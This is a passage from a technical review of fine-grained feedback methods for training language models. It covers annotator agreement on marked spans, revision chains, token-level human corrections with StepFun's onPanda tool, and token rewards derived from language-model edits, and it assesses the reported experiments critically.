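All four annotators worked on a shared set of 100 items. Their agreement on A/B choices was moderate, with a Fleiss kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators, of 0.47. If each answer wins about half the time, two annotators choose the same answer in about 73% of cases. Agreement on exact spans and their reasons was negligible. In QA-Feedback, by contrast, Wu and colleagues found higher agreement on each error category than on pairwise choices, which they attributed to more concrete definitions.

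CH-Wang and colleagues treat the variation in spans as information about the breadth of human preferences rather than as noise. They argue that annotators were not asked to mark everything, so an annotator may leave out a complaint and still consider it reasonable when someone else makes it. This is plausible, but leaving out a complaint is different from disagreeing with it. An annotator who overlooked a fault has the same preferences as the one who marked it, so only annotators who would reject the complaint add to the breadth of preferences. Low agreement can also come from different span boundaries or careless marks.

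Differences over where spans begin and end probably account for part of the disagreement, as they did in QA-Feedback, and *MisSpans* (2026) reports the same problem with false statements in fake news. Zaidan and colleagues also told their annotators not to mark everything, and 75% to 91% of the passages one person marked overlapped with a passage from at least one of the other three. It would be useful to count overlaps for the Llama answers too, but the count would need a correction for chance, because annotators highlighted about 400 words per answer and that much highlighting will often overlap by accident.

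There is also good evidence that annotators overlook things. In *Concept Annotation for Intelligent Textbooks* (2020), experts who marked concepts in a textbook disagreed mainly because they had missed concepts that they agreed should be marked. The project then added a step that let them see each other's marks and revise their own. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021) had ten people mark errors in each paragraph and compared each person with the other nine. When one person marked a word as redundant, at least one other person did too 88% of the time, but each person found only 35% of what the others had marked. This pattern is expected if people mostly mark real faults but miss many.

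However, the figure fell from 88% to 22% for errors of encyclopedic fact and 17% for errors of common sense. Some of those lone marks may be mistakes, but others may come from the only annotator in ten who knew the fact, for example that Canberra is Australia's capital. Counting matching marks can't distinguish these cases. The checklist for the Llama answers includes both repetition and factual error.

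Separating errors from legitimate disagreement requires asking the annotators again. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI*, a study of whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the labels and reasons, including their own, without names attached. They upheld 89% of their own, and at least two of the other three annotators accepted 83%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the researchers removed labels that annotators had given and later rejected. It reached 0.69 when only labels accepted by other annotators remained, although removing labels that others reject is almost bound to raise agreement. In that task, low agreement reflected both real errors and a good deal of legitimate variety.

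A similar experiment would work for marked spans. Some weeks after the first round, each annotator would see every disliked span in an answer with its reasons, in random order and without names, and say whether the complaint is fair. A few invented complaints, made by attaching reasons to random spans, would show how readily people accept whatever they are shown. There are three results to look for:

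- Annotators reject their own earlier marks almost as often as the invented ones. The marks are then mostly noise.
- Annotators accept their own marks and each other's. The disagreement then came from oversights.
- Annotators stand by their own marks while the same colleagues repeatedly reject them. They then probably want different things from an answer.

The result would likely be a mixture. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) recommend designs of this kind, with repeated judgments and every annotator judging the same items, because researchers can then estimate how much variation comes from the item, the annotator, passing lapses and particular pairs of annotators. When they reanalysed the *VariErr NLI* data, they found that some judges were consistently stricter than others, so the rejection of a complaint may reflect the judge's strictness more than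 the complaint's merit. They also warn that stable disagreement is evidence, but not proof, of different valid views, since two people may agree because they share a bad habit.

If annotators merely overlook faults, their chains can be combined in training without conflict. If one annotator dislikes a passage because it is too wordy and another because it lacks depth, their chains push the policy in opposite directions. If the marks are noisy, the policy learns nothing useful from some of the pairs.

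### Gains from revision and from single steps

CH-Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama model on several kinds of pair and had people compare the resulting answers. They summarized the comparisons as Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry scores on the scale used in chess. A model rated 100 points above another is expected to win 64% of comparisons between them. The table below gives the ratings from human judges and from an automatic judge based on GPT-4. The intervals are for the gap between each model and the one trained on all stepwise edits.

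| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | 95% interval for the gap | Elo, automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Imitation of final rewrites | | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| A/B pairs | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| First edit only | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
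| Stepwise edits, sampled | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | | 1629 |

(The 277 A/B pairs are puzzling, since 277 answers would form only about half as many pairs, and CH-Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

Most of the gain comes from revising at all. A model trained to prefer the full rewrite to the original scored 147 points above the model trained on A/B pairs, equivalent to winning 70% of comparisons. Breaking the rewrite into steps added another 22 points (53%), a gain that CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge is not statistically significant. Revision probably helps because two sampled answers usually have different strengths, so the better one may still be worse in places. A successful revision fixes specific complaints and leaves most of the rest alone.

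The human test was small, with 263 comparisons on 40 questions, or about a dozen comparisons for each of the 21 possible pairings of the seven models. Its interval for the gap between the A/B model and the stepwise model only just excludes zero. The automatic judge made 2,898 comparisons on 138 questions and gave a similar order with much narrower intervals. On its ratings, the A/B model trails the stepwise model by 207 to 291 points, while the gap between full rewrites and single steps could still be zero. The advantage of single steps over A/B pairs is therefore fairly convincing if the automatic judge is reliable, but neither test shows that single steps are better than full rewrites.

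More pairs also made little difference. A random sample of 277 stepwise pairs scored only 14 points below the full set of 1,303, which weakens the case for treating the ninefold saving per pair as a ninefold saving in useful data. But 277 first edits scored 95 points below the sample with human judges and 167 points below it with the automatic judge. Both sets consist of single edits, but the sample draws on every stage of the chains, so its edits probably address more varied faults and often start from text that earlier steps have already improved. Based on the sample, CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that marking one span per answer might be enough. That is possible, but the sampled pairs came from chains built on complete sets of marks. An annotator who marks a single span would provide something closer to the first edits, which did noticeably worse.

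CH-Wang and colleagues also write that 9% more annotation time raised the rating from 1612 to 1634. But the model rated 1612 learned from full rewrites, which require the same marks, so the extra time is better compared with the whole rise from the A/B model's 1465 to 1634.

Even in that comparison, the models differ in more than the kind of pair they were trained on. The A/B model started from the original Llama model, while the others started from a version first trained to imitate the final rewrites. Imitation alone brought no improvement (1377 against 1383), so the different starting point probably explains little, though it might have made the later training more effective. The models also used different loss functions, chosen on validation data, partly because ordinary DPO can collapse on stepwise pairs.

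A more serious gap is that no variant had the model revise its answers without human marks. In earlier work on revision pairs, such as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), the reviser is generally stronger than the model being trained, so the improvement could come from the reviser. Here Llama revised its own answers, which rules out a stronger reviser, but the gain could still come from the second attempt rather than from the annotators' complaints. CH-Wang and colleagues say they have not yet tried replacing human feedback with feedback from a language model. That experiment would help show how much the human marks contribute.

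### Whether each step is an improvement

The training treats every version as better than the last, but nobody checked that it was. CH-Wang and colleagues concede that an intermediate version may be worse than its predecessor because its style or aims have become inconsistent. Suppose the Australia answer continued, "Its harbour strengthened its case." Correcting the city in the first sentence would then wrongly imply that Canberra has a harbour. If a later step repaired this, the full rewrite would be a sound preferred response, but the policy would still have learned from the faulty intermediate version.

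Individual revisions can be questionable too. In an example from CH-Wang and colleagues, the model replaced one sentence about a diner's wish for more nacho toppings with two longer ones on why toppings matter. Readers might disagree about whether the change added depth or padding. Annotators could settle this with little effort by comparing adjacent versions from a few hundred steps, which would also measure how noisy the pairs are.

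A developer can easily inspect the pairs to see which words changed, which span prompted the change and which reasons the annotator ticked. With 80-word spans and almost four reasons each, this information is often less precise than a comment like "wrong city, the capital is Canberra", but the reasons still affect the policy indirectly, through the revised text. All the results come from one model with 8 billion parameters, and CH-Wang and colleagues leave open whether the method would improve frontier models. A stronger model might revise more reliably, but its answers would also contain fewer obvious faults for annotators to mark.

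## Human corrections at the first wrong token

CH-Wang and colleagues had people mark the faults and a language model write the repairs. If people also write the repairs, the signal contains the right words as well as the location of the wrong ones, and no model has to infer what the annotator wanted.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, tried this on a model that answers questions about images. Such models often hallucinate, describing things the image doesn't show. Annotators corrected the hallucinated segments in responses to about 1,400 prompts. The responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

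Each original and its corrected version formed a preference pair. Yu and colleagues trained on these pairs with a variant of DPO that gives corrected tokens more weight. It replaces the log-probability of a response with

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma\,|y_c|$$

where $y_u$ contains the unchanged tokens, $y_c$ the corrected ones, and $\gamma$ is 5. If an annotator changes "Sydney" to "Canberra" in the 18-word Australia answer, and each word is one token, the city's share of the weight rises from 6% to 23%.

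On a test of 146 image questions, the share of responses with a hallucinated object fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, a relative drop of 34.8%. The share with a hallucination of any kind fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, but about half of that gain came from extra training on an existing set of image questions. The extra weight on corrected tokens made little difference. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs gave the same rate for objects and 57.5% for hallucinations of any kind, a difference of three responses. The results are from 2023 and the model is now old, but they show that human corrections can improve a model.

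### Correct, cut and continue

Editing a whole response is slow, partly because an error often recurs and the editor has to fix it every time. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *onPanda*, describe a tool from the Chinese AI company StepFun that avoids this by having annotators correct one token at a time:

1. The annotator reads the response up to the first inappropriate token. A colour under each token shows how probable the model considered it.
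2. Pointing at the token brings up the model's 20 most probable candidates for that position. The annotator clicks a better one or, if none fits, types the right text.
3. The tool deletes everything after the correction, and the model continues from there.
4. The annotator reads on and repeats the process until the response is acceptable.

Applied to the Australia answer, the process might run like this:

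| Version | Text | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The capital of Australia is Sydney. It was chosen in 1908 as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. | "Sydney" to "Canberra", clicked |
| 1 | The capital of Australia is Canberra. It was chosen in 1927 as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. | "1927" to "1908", typed |
| 2 | The capital of Australia is Canberra. It was chosen in 1908 as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. | none, accepted |

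In this invented example, the first correction deletes a true sentence, and the model gets the date wrong on its second attempt (Parliament moved to Canberra in 1927). But starting again from the correction also has an advantage, because if the original had gone on to praise the harbour, the new continuation would probably not mention a harbour.

For each correction, the tool saves the position, the replacement, and the response before and after the change. Developers can reduce this to the rejected response, the rejected token with its position, and the chosen token. For the first correction above, these are version 0, "Sydney" as the sixth token, and "Canberra". Developers can also train a model to imitate the accepted response, or pair that response with each earlier version for DPO.

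The token record closely resembles the comparison of unfinished texts that Skalse and colleagues showed to be informative. It shows that the annotator prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is", so the penalty belongs on the city. It contains no judgment of the date in version 0, but the annotator has to read the date again in the next version, so the accepted response has been checked to the end. In PRM800K, by contrast, most labels stop at the first wrong step. The annotator can also mark the location of an omission at the end of a response by replacing the end marker and letting the model write more.

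A correction shows exactly where the annotator intervened and what they put there instead, but not why. The reason is obvious when "Canberra" replaces "Sydney", but less obvious when an annotator changes a harmless word to steer the model. For example, someone who wants to read about the rivalry between the two cities might replace "as" with "because". The record would then list "as" as a rejected token although nothing was wrong with it. Developers can add their own questions to the tool, including one that asks for the reason, but answering it would take annotators time.

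### Time and effort

Yang, Liu and colleagues compared onPanda with two common methods, post-editing and ranking. In post-editing, the annotator edits the model's response by hand until it is acceptable. In ranking, the annotator orders four responses and says whether the best one is acceptable. Three annotators worked on 21 image-description prompts. Each used all three methods, but never two on the same prompt.

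| | onPanda | Post-editing | Ranking four responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per prompt | 330 s | 681 s | 336 s |
| Mean time per prompt | 516 s | 711 s | 684 s |
| Prompts with an acceptable response | 21 | 21 | 11 |
| Preference pairs per prompt | 7.43 | 0.95 | 6 |
| Workload reported by annotators (0 to 10) | 3.1 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

By the median, onPanda took about half as long as post-editing and about as long as ranking. By the mean, it took 27% less time than post-editing and 25% less than ranking. Developers pay for the total time, so the means are the better guide to cost, although with 21 prompts a few hard ones can change them a lot. Ranking also produced an acceptable response for only about half of the prompts. It therefore took about 1,300 seconds per acceptable response, two and a half times as long as onPanda, which matters if a developer needs those responses.

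The number of preference pairs makes onPanda look somewhat better than it is, because the pairs overlap, as they do in chains of revisions. All the pairs for a prompt share the same accepted response. The six pairs from ranking four responses also overlap, but less.

Saving time did not obviously lower response quality. With GPT-5.5 as judge, onPanda's responses won 66.7% of their comparisons, compared with 54.8% for post-editing and 28.6% for ranking. Human evaluators chose onPanda's response over the post-edited one in 54.8% of pairs, which is close to even.

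StepFun developed onPanda and also ran the study, using its own full-time annotators. None had worked on developing the tool, but they may have known which tool their employer wanted to do best. Yang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that each method also ran on different software, so the study can't separate the effect of correcting tokens from that of a better interface.

The interface colours tokens by probability, which may affect the signal itself. An annotator remarked that the colours sped up the search for errors, because improbable tokens were more often wrong. That is plausible, but *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), a study of 30 programmers working with code suggestions, found that highlighting tokens by their probability was no better than no highlighting. Highlighting the tokens that people were most likely to edit did help.

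The colours might also influence which errors people find. If a model confidently writes "Sydney", the token appears green and an annotator in a hurry may read past it. The corrections would then partly reflect the model's confidence, and would be least reliable for its confident mistakes. A version of the study with the colours switched off could test this.

### Why closeness to the model's own text matters

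Most of the text in a corrected response comes from the model itself. Researchers call text on-policy if the model in training would be likely to produce it, and they often measure this by perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the response. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, when the model gives every token a probability of 100%. Fresh responses to the 21 prompts had a perplexity of 1.171, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 85%. Corrections with onPanda raised perplexity by 0.86%, well within the variation between fresh responses. Post-editing raised it by 36.31%, corresponding to a typical token probability of 63%.

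Fine-tuning a language model on text it would be unlikely to write can damage skills the training wasn't meant to change. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to solve short Python exercises. Training on the solutions supplied with the exercises, which had an average perplexity of 4.83, lowered the model's scores on other tasks by 35% on average. Training on correct solutions the model had written itself, which had a perplexity of 1.16, raised those scores by 3%.

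The two sets of solutions differ in more than perplexity, so Wu, Tam and colleagues also trained on the supplied solutions while ignoring every token that the model gave a probability below 40%. That excluded roughly a fifth to a quarter of the tokens, and the scores on other tasks hardly changed. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) also links lower perplexity to less forgetting, in models that process images, and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports less forgetting with on-policy methods than with ordinary fine-tuning.

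A developer can't ignore the surprising tokens in corrected responses, because they include the corrections. If training skipped the correction "Canberra", the model would not learn Australia's capital from it. onPanda limits the surprising tokens to the few places where the model went wrong, so the average perplexity of a long response can stay low even if some of the corrections are very improbable.

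Surprising text may also cause trouble in DPO, which rewards a rise in the chosen response's probability relative to the reference model. If a correction starts out extremely improbable, its probability can multiply many times over, and the loss will treat the pair as learned, while the model still almost never writes the correction. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, make this argument and list RLHF-V among the methods it affects. Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on corrected and reference responses first, so that these become more probable, and to apply DPO afterwards. (GPT-4V rather than people wrote their corrections.)

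They tested the remedy on two models and measured the share of image descriptions that contained a hallucination:

| | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 21.4% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 27.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 12.8% |

Combining fine-tuning and DPO worked best for both models, but this only partly supports the explanation. In the smaller model, fine-tuning alone removed 11.5 percentage points, DPO alone removed 12.1, and the two together removed 23.1, about the sum of their separate effects. In the larger model, the two together removed 19.0 points, more than the sum of 14.7, so fine-tuning does seem to have made DPO more effective there. DPO alone helped both models, so improbable corrections are evidently harder to learn from, but not impossible.

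### Corrections in production

StepFun also uses onPanda to produce its own training data. Its annotators have completed about 132,000 sessions on images, audio and agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), making about 388,000 corrections. In the accepted responses, the model wrote 97.0% of the tokens, and annotators selected 2.1% from the candidates and typed the remaining 0.9%. Annotators supplied about 1% of the tokens in responses about images but 6% in audio work, where responses average only 37 tokens.

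For about 85% of the corrections, annotators clicked a suitable candidate from the model's 20 most probable tokens. These corrections indicate which of its own options the model should prefer. Typed corrections can also supply words that the model would hardly ever have produced.

The recorded work comes to almost 23,000 hours, or about three and a half minutes per correction, including the time spent reading responses that needed no correction. Half of the image sessions took less than 1.65 minutes, but this median is a poor basis for a budget because the total hours imply an average of more than 8 minutes. Either a minority of sessions took very long or the total includes time that the session timer didn't record, but Yang, Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

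The method depends on errors being sparse. In the image work, 49% of accepted responses needed no correction. If a model makes a mistake in every sentence, each new continuation soon contains another, and the annotator ends up writing much of the response. The agent work shows some signs of this. Annotators typed 37% of the corrections there, compared with 25% for images and 13% for audio, and half of the sessions took more than 31 minutes. Yang, Liu and colleagues attribute the extra typing to models that are not yet well adapted to these tasks.

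### Agreement on the first wrong token

To measure agreement, StepFun collected four independent annotations of the same initial response for each of 21 image-description prompts. For each annotation, Yang, Liu and colleagues located the first token at which the accepted response differed from the original. Two annotators chose the same position in 30.95% of comparisons, compared with 0.20% for random choices. When positions up to four tokens apart counted as matches, agreement rose to 44.44%, compared with about 1.84% by chance.

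Annotators clearly share some judgments about where responses go wrong, but random choice is a weak baseline for measuring their agreement. A chance rate of 0.20% implies responses of about 500 tokens, many of which would be words like "the" that people seldom correct. Two annotators could agree well above chance just by considering only names and numbers, or by following the same probability colours.

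Much of the disagreement in QA-Feedback was about where an error begins and ends. Such boundary disagreements matter less here, since the four-token tolerance resolves only about a fifth of the disagreements. In more than half of the comparisons, the annotators intervened more than four tokens apart, or one accepted a response that the other corrected.

The rule of correcting the first error probably makes this worse. If a description has one error near the beginning and another near the end, an annotator who misses the early one will correct the late one. A colleague who notices both will correct the early one, so the two will be recorded as disagreeing completely, even if each would accept the other's correction. The earlier studies of marked text showed that people overlook many faults.

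As in a chain of revisions, an overlooked error does little harm to the comparison itself. It does more harm by remaining in the accepted response, because a model that learns to imitate that response will learn the error too.

When two annotators corrected the same position, they chose the same replacement 69.44% of the time, so only about one comparison in five matched in both position and replacement. Different replacements can be equally good. After "The capital of Australia is", one annotator might choose "Canberra" and another "not", expecting the model to continue with "Sydney but Canberra". A training method that accepted only one of these tokens would be too strict.

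### Whether language models can make the same corrections

If language models could find the first wrong token as people do, developers would need fewer annotators. To test whether they can, StepFun released Panda-CVL, a dataset of 7,491 mostly Chinese annotation sessions about images. The test portion contains 652 accepted responses and 1,474 faulty earlier versions that annotators then corrected. The model being tested sees a prompt and a response, and must either accept the response or replace the first wrong text.

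OpenAI's GPT-6 did best on the faulty responses. It found the annotated position in 24.46% of them and also matched the annotator's replacement in 15.83%, but it accepted only 17.38% of the responses that annotators had accepted. GPT-5.5 accepted 53.37% of those but found the annotated position in just 15.26% of the faulty ones. GPT-5.5's overall score, which combines both parts of the task, was 17.09%, slightly higher than GPT-6's 16.57%. Some of GPT-6's objections may be fair, since an accepted response can still contain a fault that the annotator missed or thought too small to correct. But a developer who used GPT-6 to screen responses would get many objections that annotators did not share.

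GPT-6's score of 24.46% can't be compared directly with the 30.95% agreement between human annotators, because the figures come from different test sets. The human figure covers initial responses to 21 prompts, and two annotators who both accept a response count as agreeing. The model figure covers only faulty responses, many of which an annotator had already partly corrected. Those corrections may have removed the most obvious errors, which would make the task harder. The responses may also differ in length, and an exact match is easier in a short one. Each faulty response in Panda-CVL has only one annotator's correction as its reference, so the score doesn't show how many of GPT-6's non-matching choices a second person would have made.

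### The missing training experiment

No experiment yet shows that corrections from onPanda improve a model. Yang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and report that they are developing a token-level counterpart of DPO to test whether the corrections help. RLHF-V's results are somewhat encouraging, but its annotators corrected every hallucinated segment in a response, and its training used complete responses rather than single tokens.

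Training on single positions is at least technically possible. *Antislop* (2025) describes a method for reducing repetitive phrases. At a single position, it trains the model to prefer several chosen tokens over a rejected one, while keeping its predictions for the rest of the vocabulary close to the reference model's. Allowing several chosen tokens would also help when annotators prefer different replacements. But avoiding a stock phrase is a different task from learning a fact. A model that has learned to write "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is" may still write "Sydney" after "Australia's seat of government is", so a useful experiment would have to test such rewordings.

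The corrections are on-policy only for the model that wrote the responses, so they may also lose value as training changes that model or if a developer uses them to train another one. Yang, Liu and colleagues propose updating the model after each batch of annotations, so that people always correct its latest version. This would keep the data close to on-policy but require annotators for as long as training continues.

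## Minimal edits written by a language model

StepFun's annotators spent about three and a half minutes on each correction. A language model can revise a whole response for about a cent, so several research groups have used one as the editor. They give it the rejected response from a preference pair and ask for a better version with as few changes as possible. A program then compares the two versions to find the words the editor removed, which count as bad, and the words it added, which count as good.

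### How edit distance marks words

The comparison relies on edit distance, which a program computes by extending the two texts one word at a time. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ words of the original, $a_1 \dots a_i$, and the first $j$ words of the revision, $b_1 \dots b_j$. Then $D(i,0)=i$, $D(0,j)=j$, and otherwise

$$D(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} D(i-1,j) + 1 & \text{delete } a_i \\ D(i,j-1) + 1 & \text{insert } b_j \\ D(i-1,j-1) + \mathbb{1}(a_i \neq b_j) & \text{keep or substitute} \end{cases}$$

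Keeping a word adds nothing to the distance, and every other operation adds 1. The table shows the distances for three words of the Australia answer, with the original down the side and the revision across the top.

| | (nothing) | Australia | is | Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Australia | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| is | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sydney | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom right cell gives the distance, which is 1. To find the edits, the program works back to the top left, moving each time to the cell that supplied the minimum. All the moves are diagonal. One substitutes "Canberra" for "Sydney", and the others keep "is" and "Australia". The rest of the answer is the same in both versions, so the distance for the whole answer is also 1. "Sydney" gets a negative label in the original, "Canberra" gets a positive one in the revision, and every other word is neutral.

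This works well because the editor changed only the wrong word. Other revisions produce misleading labels:

| Revision | Distance | Labels in the original |
|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" becomes "Canberra" | 1 | The wrong word is negative |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra." gains the missing sentence on why it was chosen | 12 | Every word is neutral, though the answer was incomplete |
| "Sydney and Melbourne" becomes "Melbourne and Sydney" | 2 | Two harmless words are negative |
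| "It was chosen in 1908 as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne" becomes "Parliament settled on it in 1908 because neither Sydney nor Melbourne would yield" | 11 | Most of a correct sentence is negative |

An omission leaves no wrong word to mark. With onPanda, an annotator could replace the end marker to show that an answer stopped too soon, but edit distance matches the end of one version with the end of the other. The paraphrase in the last row produces eleven edits without correcting anything, while the change that matters most to the reader produces one, so the paraphrase dominates the signal if every edit has the same weight. Two alignments of that row tie at eleven edits. One keeps "Sydney" and "Melbourne" and the other substitutes both, so the label on those names depends on how the program breaks ties.

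### Token rewards from Claude's edits

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, took preference pairs from AlpacaFarm, a test environment for preference training, and had Claude 2 edit each rejected response. They paired each edited response with its unedited version and did not use the chosen responses from AlpacaFarm, so the number of pairs stayed the same.

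In their example, an answer wrongly lists iron among the three most abundant elements in the Earth's crust. The edit replaces "iron" with "aluminum", then rewrites most of a later sentence about iron to match, so correcting one factual mistake changes many words.

The pairs train a reward model that gives each token a reward $r_t$. The score of a response with $T$ tokens is the average, $R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t r_t$, which goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. Let $U_0$ be the unchanged tokens and $U_1$ the changed ones, with $i$ for the edited version and $j$ for the original. The loss for a pair is

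$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\big(\tfrac{1}{T^i}-\tfrac{1}{T^j}\big)\sum_{t\in U_0} r_t + \tfrac{1}{T^i}\sum_{t\in U_1} r_t^i - \tfrac{1}{T^j}\sum_{t\in U_1} r_t^j\Big)$$

If both versions have the same length, the first term disappears. For the Australia answer, with one token per word, only $(r_{\text{Canberra}} - r_{\text{Sydney}})/18$ remains inside the brackets. Training then raises the reward for "Canberra" and lowers the reward for "Sydney".

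This result depends on the assumption that unchanged tokens earn the same reward in both versions. That assumption would rule out the wrong split in the earlier example, which penalized "1908" only in the Sydney answer. But the reward model could still learn that split, because nothing in the loss enforces the assumption. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that their way of allocating rewards works.

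Averaging also causes a problem when an edit adds text. If Claude adds nine words to an 18-word answer, each unchanged word has a coefficient of $\frac{1}{27}-\frac{1}{18}=-\frac{1}{54}$. The reward model can then reduce its loss by lowering the rewards for words that were fine. One of the paper's examples is an edit of this kind, adding an explanation of academic terms.

Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with PPO and had Claude compare its answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model:

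| Preference pairs | Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | whole response | 46.5% ± 1.8 |
| Edited by Claude | whole response | 51.2% ± 1.8 |
| Edited by Claude | each token | 51.6% ± 1.8 |

The reported gain of up to 5.1 percentage points is the difference between the top and bottom rows. The edited pairs account for 4.7 of those points, and token rewards add only 0.4, far less than the margin of error. But token rewards halved the PPO training time, from four hours to two on eight GPUs. This fits the earlier toxicity experiment, where more frequent rewards also sped up learning.

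Even the 4.7 points are uncertain. The 46.5% comes from the AlpacaFarm paper rather than a new run, so a different judge may have scored it. Claude also both wrote the edits and judged the results, which may favour a policy that has learned Claude's style. Finally, Claude 2 was much stronger than LLaMA-7B, so the policy may have improved because of Claude 2's knowledge rather than because the edits were small.

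A reward model trained on the edited pairs picked the better response 85.2% of the time, compared with 58.2% for one trained on the original pairs. Xu and colleagues don't specify whether the test pairs contained edits. If the test pairs did, the first model may have reached 85.2% partly by recognizing Claude's writing.

### A rewriter's probabilities as rewards

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*, use edits to train a second model, whose probabilities then serve as rewards. Their method, RLMEC, applies to mathematics and multiple-choice questions with known solutions:

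1. The policy attempts the questions. Claude 2 receives a sample of its wrong solutions together with the correct ones, identifies the first wrong step, and rewrites each wrong solution with minimal changes.
2. A smaller model, the rewriter, learns to do the same from Claude's examples. It starts from the same fine-tuned model as the policy.
3. For each token in the policy's solutions, the rewriter computes the probability that it would write that token in a corrected version.
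4. PPO trains the policy with rewards based on these probabilities.

The reward for token $t_j$ in a solution $\hat{s}$ to question $q$ is

$$R_j = \mathrm{clip}\big(P_{\mathrm{RM}}(t_j \mid q, s, \hat{s}, t_{<j}) - 0.5,\; \alpha,\; \beta\big)$$

where $s$ is the correct solution. For wrong solutions, $\alpha$ is −0.1 and $\beta$ is 0. For correct ones, $\alpha$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 0.5. Suppose the rewriter gives "Sydney" a probability of 2% and "1908" a probability of 97%. Subtracting 0.5 leaves −0.48 and +0.47, and clipping changes these to −0.1 and 0. The policy receives a small penalty for the city and nothing for the date. Since any probability below 40% leads to the full penalty, the reward in wrong solutions is almost a yes-or-no label.

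RLMEC combines the edit proxy with a confidence proxy. Under edit distance, a word counts as bad if the editor changed it in one particular revision. RLMEC instead uses the rewriter's confidence that the word should stay. This confidence is more informative than the policy's own, because the rewriter has the correct solution in its prompt and has learned to copy everything except errors.

The change may also help with omissions. If "not" is missing from a sentence, the rewriter should give a low probability to the word that follows the gap, so the penalty at least falls next to the mistake. Paraphrases remain a problem, because a rewriter that learned from careless edits will also give low probabilities to harmless words.

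RLMEC adds an imitation term, which trains the policy to write the corrected solution $\tilde{s}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IR}} = -\sum_{t_j \in \tilde{s}} w_j \log P_\theta(t_j \mid q, t_{<j})$$

The weight $w_j$ is $\gamma$ for tokens that edit distance identifies as added or substituted, and $\phi\gamma$ for the others, where $\phi$ reduces their influence. Chen and colleagues call this term a regularization, meaning that it is meant to keep training stable.

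With a 13-billion-parameter policy, RLMEC raised average accuracy from 64.7% to 68.6% on question answering and from 41.0% to 44.3% on mathematics. The best competing methods reached 66.4% and 43.1%. The table shows the results on four of the tests when Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method. ECQA covers common sense, ARC covers science, and GSM8k and MMLU-Math cover mathematics.

| Training | ECQA | ARC | GSM8k | MMLU-Math |
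|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.1 | 62.5 | 56.6 | 41.3 |
| Full RLMEC | 79.5 | 65.2 | 58.2 | 45.1 |
| Without token-level rewards | 78.8 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 44.5 |
| Imitation only | 77.9 | 64.2 | 58.6 | 43.8 |
| Without imitation | 74.3 | 61.3 | 7.4 | 20.1 |

Imitation alone achieved at least half of the gain on every test. Adding token-level rewards raised scores by 0.6 to 0.7 points on three tests (6 to 16 questions) but lost three questions on GSM8k. Without imitation, the token-level rewards left the policy worse than before training on all four tests, and its score on grade-school mathematics collapsed. Chen and colleagues explain that there are too many possible solutions for the policy to find correct ones from rewards alone. The experiment supports training on corrected solutions much more strongly than it supports using the rewriter's probabilities.

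### Different uses of the edited words

Three other methods start with the same step but treat the edited words differently. *Beyond Imitation* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced FIGA. *TLCR* (token-level continuous reward, 2024) trains a model to score tokens. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) adapts DPO in a method called BMC. In all three, the editing model can use a better response while revising the worse one.

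| Method | Editor | Added words | Removed words | Unchanged words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIGA | GPT-3.5 Turbo | policy imitates them | policy avoids them if it had been confident in them | ignored |
| TLCR | GPT-4 | positive examples for the scoring model | negative examples | neutral examples |
| BMC | GPT-4 | extra weight in DPO | extra weight in DPO | ordinary weight |

**FIGA** uses the labels most directly. For the Australia answer, its loss is

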